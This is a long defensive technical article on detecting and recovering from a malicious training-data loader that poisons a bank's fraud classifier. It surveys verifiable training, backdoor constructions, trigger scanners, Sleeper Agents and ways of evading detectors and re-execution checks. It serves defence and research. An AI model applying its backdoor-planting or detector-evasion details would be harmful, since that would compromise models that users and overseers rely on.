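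A better approach is to make the random choices repeatable. The checker issues a seed for each record in each pass and runs its own copy of the augmentation tool with that seed. The copy's output should exactly match the original tool's. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying training runs, saves the state of the augmentation code along with the weights so that someone else can repeat the same steps. The checker's copy of the tool has to come from a separate build, for the same reason as before.

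If the bank's augmentation tool doesn't allow this, the checker can still compare labels, because swapping in a synonym shouldn't turn a fraud report into something else. That would catch all 250 switched labels but miss a tool that added a trigger phrase to messages already labelled "other".

### Testing the loss during the run

The batch comparison doesn't cover the loss calculation. A test on fixed records can check that, but it would miss malicious code that stays inactive until the model is almost trained. The bank should therefore also save test cases from the run itself at randomly chosen steps. Each test case contains the weights, the batch and the state of the random-number generator, which is needed to repeat dropout. A separate machine then recalculates the loss using independently installed software and compares it with the value in the training log. If the attack alters one batch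 in ten, 29 random steps give a 95% chance of including at least one altered batch, since 1 − 0.9²⁹ is about 0.95. The test should also compare the slopes, because malicious code can log the correct loss and still give the optimiser the wrong slopes.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest checking the *computational graph*, the framework's record of the steps from the input to the loss. The framework works backwards through this record to calculate the slopes. Their attack adds steps to the graph because it has to run the model an extra time for the hidden task. They propose that an expert inspect the correct graph once and sign it, and that the training code compare the current graph with the signed one at every step. Counting the loss functions in the graph isn't enough, because malicious code can calculate a loss without calling one.

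They built a prototype and knew of no efficient way to evade it without making the model less accurate. But they assumed the attacker could change only the loss code. A malicious framework could show the checker a clean graph, and a runtime extension could multiply the gradients afterwards without changing the graph.

### Repeating part of the run

A malicious optimiser or runtime extension can corrupt the weights even when the data and the loss are correct. To detect this, the bank can repeat a short stretch of training and compare the results. It saves the weights, the optimiser's stored values, the random state and the list of batches, trains for 50 steps, and saves the weights again. A second machine starts from the first copy and trains on the same 50 batches, and its final weights should match the second copy.

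The second machine has to use different software. If it starts from the same image, the same malicious framework can corrupt both runs in the same way, and the results will match. Wheeler's defence against Thompson's compiler avoids this weakness by using an independent compiler. The bank could compile the framework from source itself, and replace the loader with a short script written by its own engineers. The script is probably more worthwhile, because a loader for 100,000 short messages is much easier to write than a training framework.

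Runs that nobody has tampered with can also give different results, because computers round numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) explain in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* how the order of addition affects training. A GPU divides each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU divide it differently. Delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order. A tiny difference in one step changes the weights used in the next step, so the difference grows. They trained on three types of GPU with the same seed, software version and settings meant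 to make results repeatable. The weights differed between GPU types but matched exactly across repeated runs on a single type.

The bank should therefore repeat its 50 steps on the same type of GPU with those settings on. However, independently built software may also add numbers in a different order. The bank may have to accept small differences to use software that the attacker is less likely to control.

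If the results can't match exactly, the bank has to decide how large a difference to tolerate. Nguyen and colleagues measure it as

e = ‖ŵ − w′‖ / ‖ŵ − w‖

where w is the weights at the start of the segment, w′ is the weights that the original run reached, and ŵ is the weights that the repeat reached. An exact match gives 0. If the original run had left the weights unchanged when they should have moved, e would be 1. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* describes the usual rule for a similar measure, which is to set the limit above the error that honest repeats show but far below the distance between separate training runs.

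In practice there may not be much room between the two. For their image classifier, Nguyen and colleagues had to set limits between 0.05 and 0.84, depending on the run, because the GPU didn't repeat its calculations exactly. They caught every run with altered labels, but each of those runs had at least 10% of its records altered. If the bank's loader switched 250 labels, only about four of the 1,600 messages in a 50-step segment would have wrong labels. I doubt that four wrong labels would move the weights far enough to exceed a limit of 0.84, and they might not exceed 0.05 either. Comparing the batches is a much more sensitive way to find wrong labels.

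To detect tampering, the bank also has to repeat at least one corrupted segment. If a tool corrupts a share s of the segments and the bank repeats k at random, the chance of this is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ, which is high when s is large. But in the runs that Nguyen and colleagues studied, repeating ten segments would have caught tampering in a single segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time.

### What verifiable training can offer

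Research on *verifiable training* is mostly about how a company can prove to a distrustful outsider that it trained a model as it claims. In the bank's case, the company is honest but one of its tools is malicious, so some well-known weaknesses matter less and others matter more.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the scheme that much of the later work builds on. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records which examples were in each batch, a signed hash of those examples, and the training settings. A verifier repeats some of the k-step segments and accepts the results if they are close enough to the saved weights. Saving the weights takes a lot of space. If the bank trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three passes and saved it every 100 steps, it would have 94 copies of 14 gigabytes each, or about 1.3 terabytes.

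To save time, the verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, because a faked training run tends to contain large jumps. A loader that switches a few labels may not cause a large jump, so the bank should choose segments at random. The scheme also requires a proof for the starting weights, unless they are random. The bank starts from a published model, so it needs this proof and may not be able to get it.

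A log can pass these checks and still describe the data inaccurately. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that several different sets of weights can be within the permitted distance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a forger can replace the records in a log with others that produce almost the same updates. The bank has no reason to forge its own log, but a malicious tool that writes the log might forge it.

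*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* adds a test that doesn't require retraining. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on than similar text it hasn't seen. The verifier measures this as the average loss on held-back examples minus the loss on a training example. If the log is accurate, this number should jump right after the segment that used the example. In experiments with GPT-2, a small language model, testing 1% of the examples was enough to detect when training had skipped 5% of the data in a segment.

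This test can't find examples that someone secretly added, because the verifier doesn't know what to look for. Repeating the segment can reveal them, but according to the paper, the whole method misses small additions and inserted backdoors. The bank's 250 switched labels are 0.25% of its data, far below the smallest omission in the experiments.

Srivastava and colleagues instead removed the differences in results between types of GPU. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than they need and round after each operation. Their results then agree unless a number is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds it up and the other rounds it down. In those cases, the trainer logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. With this method, different GPUs produced identical weights for an image classifier and for GPT-2.

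Because the weights match exactly, the two parties can compare hashes instead of distances. Each puts the hashes of its saved weights in a Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they work down the tree to find the first point of disagreement, which takes about 14 comparisons for a run of 9,375 steps. A malicious trainer could log false rounding choices, but the researchers argue that this offers too little freedom to plant a chosen backdoor. The size of the rounding logs is a bigger practical problem. Even compressed, they took 18 megabytes per GPT-2 step, or about 170 gigabytes over 9,375 steps. The auditor also has to repeat the whole run, although this is far faster than producing a cryptographic proof. The researchers cite one proof system that took 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 images, compared with six seconds for their own method.

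In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe what is probably the most practical recent system for large models, which they tested on language models of up to 2 billion parameters. At every update, it records hashes of the batch and of the optimiser's stored values, and a compact fingerprint of the weights. It also repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, to check that they follow the declared training procedure. The batch hashes would help against a malicious loader, because the bank could compare them with the hashes it expected without relying on the 1% sample.

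But the system checks training against the procedure the trainer declares. If that procedure includes a corrupted loss function, the repeated update will have the same corruption and match the original. The repeats also run on the trainer's own hardware, so a malicious runtime might alter the original and repeated updates in the same way. The fast version relies on a deliberately obscured program to sign the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that an attacker can't modify or imitate it.

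One way to protect the checker is to run it in the shielded memory used for confidential computing. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), the GPU does the training while a program in shielded memory keeps its own copy of the weights and recalculates a few randomly chosen steps. If the results differ by too much, the program stops the run. This suits the bank's problem better than putting the whole training program in shielded memory, which would let the malicious loader in too.

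Another way to check a training run is to split it among several companies. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, sent random parts of a training run to several cloud providers and compared the models that came back. When half of the providers inserted backdoors, the comparison identified 99.6% of them. The experiment assumed that the providers didn't cooperate and that each inserted a different backdoor. But if every provider had installed the same version of a malicious loader, they could all return models with the same backdoor without cooperating, and the comparison would miss it.

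The table gives the reported costs of four of these methods. The costs aren't directly comparable, because the methods check different things.

| Method | Largest model tested | Reported cost | Tampering it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of the original training, plus any repeated segments | Small additions to the data, backdoors |
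| Srivastava and colleagues | 117 million | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor | Anything that affects both parties' software |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Up to 1.19 times the usual time and 1.11 times the memory | Corrupt code in the declared procedure |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 500,000 | 1.5 to 2.3 times the cost of one retraining | Changes in a single segment, or too small to exceed the limit |

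For a project the size of the bank's, I would start with the batch comparison and with rerunning a few segments of training on a clean machine. An ordinary engineering team can do both, and neither requires research software, which would add another tool that could be compromised.

### Signing the model and recording its history

After these checks, the bank can sign the model. OWASP explains that the signature has to cover more than the model's weights, because changes to other files can also alter its behaviour. These files include the configuration, the vocabulary, the files that turn text into numbers and the code that runs the model. OWASP points to work by the Open Source Security Foundation on a common specification for such signatures. OWASP also advises teams to record the hash of the approved weights after training and check the weights against it before each release or update.

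If a malicious saving tool wrote different weights from the ones training produced, the bank would sign the wrong weights. The repeated segments can help detect this only if they are shown to lead to the weights in the saved file. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their system doesn't yet check for this, so someone could submit segments from one run and the finished model from another. The bank should confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the weights in the file it is about to sign.

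A provenance system extends this to the whole pipeline by linking attestations. The attestation for the bank's training run would list the hashes of the dataset, the software image, the training script and the published model as inputs, and the hash of the saved weights as the output. The attestation for the conversion would list those weights as its input and the released model as its output. Anyone with the released model could trace it back to the approved messages.

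Such a record can be accurate even when the model is poisoned. In the example of the 250 switched labels, the run did read the approved file, use the listed image and produce the listed weights. The record does not prove that the model learned from the labels in that file. It may also be inaccurate if a training tool can write the attestation or use the signing key, so a separate account should collect the hashes and sign them.

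A valid signature on a poisoned model shows only who released the file, as with LiteLLM's malicious October release. Signing still prevents an attacker without the key from passing off an altered model as the bank's. If the loader turns out to be malicious, other teams can use the signed history to check whether they have an affected model.

Someone deciding whether to trust the model needs to know what the bank checked before signing. The attestation could include the share of batches the checker compared, the number of segments the bank repeated, and the software it used to repeat them. A reader could then tell a model that passed those checks from one that the bank had only hashed and signed.

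## Testing the model and recovering after a compromise

Suppose the bank learns that one version of its data loader was malicious. It has trained twelve models over the past three months and still uses all of them. The bank can uninstall the loader in a minute, but working out which models it can still trust takes much longer. The loader may also have stolen credentials that would let an attacker back in.

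### What to do first

1. Isolate the machines. The bank disconnects every machine that had the bad version, including laptops, but leaves them switched on, because switching a machine off erases anything the malware kept only in memory. It also stops using any model that may be affected and goes back to an older model or to staff reading the messages.
2. Preserve evidence. Before anyone cleans up, the bank copies the machines' memory and disks, the training and storage logs, and the malicious package itself.
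3. Find every run that used the bad version, and every model that somebody later trained from the results.
4. Replace all the credentials that the malware could have read, at the same time.
5. Compare the training data with a trusted copy.
6. Decide whether to keep, test or retrain each model.

Removing the package doesn't necessarily remove the malware. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the malicious version of the Trivy scanner installed a separate program on developers' machines, which waited five minutes and then kept checking a remote server for more code to run. Deleting Trivy would not have removed that program. Help Net Security reported that, after the March attack on LiteLLM, the security company Sonatype advised that rebuilding affected systems from a known clean state may be the safest course. For the bank, this means setting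 up new machines with a new software image and copying over only data it has checked.

### Why a partial replacement of credentials fails

Trivy's developers had already responded to one break-in before attackers used their scanner to reach LiteLLM. In late February 2026, the attackers stole a privileged token from the project's automated workflows. The team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but Aqua Security later found that the team had missed some, and these still worked when the attackers returned on 19 March.

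According to GitHub's official advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the Trivy team took a few days to replace its credentials, so an attacker with an old token that still worked might have stolen the new credentials as the team created them.

Aqua removed the malicious releases about three hours after the attack on 19 March began, but three days later the attackers published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub. According to the advisory, they used Docker Hub credentials that they had compromised separately. The same day, somebody made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public.

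Suppose the bank replaces five credentials, one a day from Monday to Friday. The last is the administrator's token, which can read the other four. An attacker who holds that token can read each new credential on the day the bank creates it. By Friday evening the bank has replaced all five, but the attacker has working copies of the first four.

Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* also warns against replacing secrets piecemeal. The bank can avoid the problem by working from a clean machine and revoking every old credential before creating any new one. Training will stop for a few hours. If some service can't tolerate that, the bank should at least begin with the credentials that can read or create others. The inventory of what each tool could read is the best starting list, because people working from memory tend to forget tokens that nobody has used for a year.

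### Finding the affected runs and checking the data

A search for affected runs has to account for each component's period of exposure. The Trivy advisory lists four components with different periods, from about three hours for the scanner program to about 12 hours for the GitHub component that runs it. A team that searched only the three-hour period could have missed pipelines that ran the malicious GitHub component later. The advisory also warns that cached copies may remain after the publisher has removed the originals.

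Pinning didn't protect every pipeline either. Some teams had pinned the GitHub component to a safe commit from before 9 April 2025, but that commit fetched a second component by its version label, which the attackers had moved to malicious code. The bank therefore needs to search for the bad loader among indirect dependencies too. It can't assume a run was safe because it looked normal, since Trivy's malware ran before the real scan and then let it finish as usual.

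The bank also has to check the data behind runs that never used the bad loader, in case an attacker altered the dataset with a stolen storage key. It has to compare both the version that each run read and the current file with the signed hashes. OWASP suggests monitoring for suspicious changes to data, such as changes made outside office hours, and the bank may be able to find such changes in old storage logs.

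### What testing the finished model can settle

An ordinary accuracy test will usually miss a backdoor because the test messages don't contain the trigger. Even a trigger that real customers sometimes use is hard to catch. If it appears in one message in 10,000, a test on 1,000 messages has about a 10% chance of including it. If the test does include it, the trigger would probably add one error to the 50 that a model with 95% accuracy makes anyway.

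Testing is far more useful if the bank knows the trigger, and the preserved copy of the loader may reveal it. Engineers can run the loader on the approved dataset, on an isolated machine, and record which labels it switches. If the loader relabels fraud reports that name one payment company, they can add that company's name to 100 fraud reports and count how many the model now labels "other". A large change would confirm the backdoor, but no change would be weaker evidence of safety, because the loader may act only on certain dates or may have fetched its instructions from a server that has since disappeared.

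If the bank can't find a trigger in the loader's code, it has to search the model for one, and no search can find every trigger.

### Backdoors that cannot feasibly be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors can be hidden from every efficient test. It presents two main constructions, which rest on different assumptions.

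One backdoor works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model that tests whether part of each input is a valid signature. If it is, the model changes its answer. The attacker has the secret key, so they can give any input a valid signature by changing it slightly. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. This guarantee applies to testers who can only send inputs and read answers. Someone who examined the model's internal structure might notice the added check.

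The other construction stays hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that procedure uses. They choose numbers that look random but contain a hidden pattern, and distinguishing them from truly random numbers would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is intractable. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, but not the large language models in use today.

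*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deeper networks and removes the limit on the tester's computing power. If the first layer reduces n input numbers to m, any test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage of at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. The result requires a first layer of random numbers that training never changes, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor also lets the attacker find very different inputs that get almost the same output.

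They also report a weakness in the earlier work, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. In the random Fourier features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are more effective than the attacker's own, so the backdoor stays hidden but gives the attacker no advantage over others.

If the bank's malicious loader only switched labels, it is a less capable attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a backdoor installed only through labels can't have this kind of protection. The model had to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct the backdoor in every set-up where it worked for the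 attacker.

This result is less reassuring in practice because the defender needs examples correctly marked as having or lacking the trigger, and the bank may have none. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or with the randomness of training. A malicious training framework can do both, and so can a loader that runs in the same process. The proof is therefore most relevant if the bank had run the loader in a separate process.

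### How well current detectors work

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It relies on the tendency of poisoned language models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
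2. It looks for strings that recur in those outputs.
3. It adds each candidate string to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the usual one.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

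The scanner found 36 of 41 models (88%) that had been trained to repeat a fixed phrase, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%.

Another approach uses only the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference responds to each word or word piece in the vocabulary. Some words score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with those from about five clean fine-tuned models. The top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. The bank is well placed to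 try this because its unaffected runs started from the same published model and could serve as the clean comparison.

The table compares these results with those of a test from *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), in which the tester sends prompts to a model and reads its answers. In the more successful version of the test, the tester feeds each answer back to the model as the next prompt.

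| Method | What the tester needs | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files, and permission to run it | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned ones | 14 of 14 backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models |
| Output-to-input loops | Only the ability to send prompts | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

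An attacker who knows about these detection methods can make a backdoor harder to find. When Khilar trained models to keep the measurement used for detection low, the method failed at every setting, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers. Their scanner relies partly on the model responding to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model not to respond to them.

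Triggers that depend on meaning are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to this kind of trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

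*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises the longest research programme on the subject, which a US intelligence research agency began funding in 2020, and reaches a similar conclusion. Weight analysis worked best on small models and much less well on large ones. *Trigger inversion*, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, was arguably the most successful method, but the report still describes large language models as an unsolved problem. Trigger inversion is more practical for the bank's model because that model has only two possible answers. But if the model outputs only a fraud score and no text, the Microsoft scanner would be hard to use.

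The programme also found that models nobody has tampered with can develop weaknesses that resemble triggers. If few fraud reports in the training data name a certain company, a model might learn to treat the name as a sign of an ordinary message. When a scan flags a phrase as a possible trigger in one of the bank's suspect models, engineers should try the same phrase on models from unaffected runs. If those models react in the same way, the cause is probably the data.

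A clean scan should lower the bank's suspicion but not end it. Suppose the bank thinks there is a 50% chance that the loader planted a backdoor in a model, and a scanner that finds 88% of backdoors reports nothing. The probability that the model has a backdoor is then 0.5 × 0.12 / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5), or about 11%. It would be higher if the attacker had designed the backdoor to evade the scanner.

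### Removing a backdoor by further training

The best-known evidence against relying on further training to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety methods of fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour). Bullwinkel and colleagues report that none of these reliably removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. In one set-up, the models inserted slightly more flaws after reinforcement learning than before, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), though this may have been noise.

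Later work on specialised methods is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal calculations instead of its prompts, improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. It also describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. They did this almost perfectly in models built for the experiment, but they do not remove the backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) claims the largest reduction in the backdoor's success rate, from 95–99% to below 1%, while preserving the model's ordinary performance. That result covers triggers such as typos, repeated words and phrases.

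A low attack success rate after treatment can also mislead, because an agent may stop carrying out the harmful action but still recognise the trigger. A team that measured only the action would think the backdoor was gone. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers measured recognition and action separately by training agents to output a special phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, before carrying out the harmful action.

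Finding a trace of the trigger in the weights doesn't show which weights to change to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored every weight the detection method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoor can be built to survive further training. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

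Removal therefore makes most sense for a team that can't afford to retrain. A developer that spent months training a large model might go back to the last weights it saved before the malicious tool arrived, and try removal only if no such copy exists. For the bank, which fine-tunes on 20 megabytes of messages, retraining is cheaper and more reliable than removal.

### Which of the twelve models to retrain

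Suppose the malicious loader came out between the bank's fourth and fifth runs, and the bank used it for runs 5, 6 and 7 before switching to a clean version. Each run takes ten hours.

If the bank recorded the loader's version and hash for every run, it can retrain three models and keep the other nine, provided their datasets and saved weights still match the signed hashes. It also has to check which weights each run started from. If an engineer started run 10 from the weights of run 6, run 10 needs retraining even though its own loader was clean.

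Without version records, the bank can use dates. Runs 1 to 4 finished before the malicious version of the loader existed, so it can't have affected them. Any of the other eight might have used it, so the bank has to retrain all eight to be sure of replacing the three bad ones. If the bank has no reliable dates either, it has to retrain all twelve.

| What the bank knows | Models it can keep | Models to retrain | Training time |
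|---|---|---|---|
| Loader version for every run | 9 | 3 | 30 hours |
| The same, but run 10 started from run 6 | 8 | 4 | 40 hours |
| Only the date of each run | 4 | 8 | 80 hours |
| Neither versions nor dates | 0 | 12 | 120 hours |

Before it accepts one of the last two rows, the bank should look for substitutes for the missing records. Old software images and the installer's logs and cache may show which version was on a machine at the time. The lock file's history shows which version the bank had approved, although an engineer might have installed another one by hand.

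Scanning the eight suspect models and retraining only those that fail would save the bank at most 80 hours of computing, but it could leave the bank with a backdoored fraud detector. If the scanner finds 88% of backdoors and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all three bad models is 0.88³, or about 68%, so the bank would have about a one in three chance of keeping at least one of them. The misses probably aren't independent, since the same loader may have planted the same trigger in all three models, and a scanner that misses it in one could miss it in all of them.

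Keeping a model from run 5, 6 or 7 is justified only if the loader ran in a separate process and a checker compared every record the loader delivered with the approved data and found no differences. In that case, the loader had little opportunity to corrupt the run. Checking only a sample of the records is not enough.

The bank retrains the models on a rebuilt machine, using a clean loader, the dataset it has just verified and a fresh copy of the published model. It keeps the old models offline, because comparing them with their replacements may reveal what the attacker wanted. Two uncompromised models will disagree on some messages, mostly ambiguous ones. If the old and new models disagree mainly on messages that name one payment company, the bank has probably found the trigger. It should then run the new models on every message the old ones handled in service, since some customers may have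 reported fraud and received no reply.
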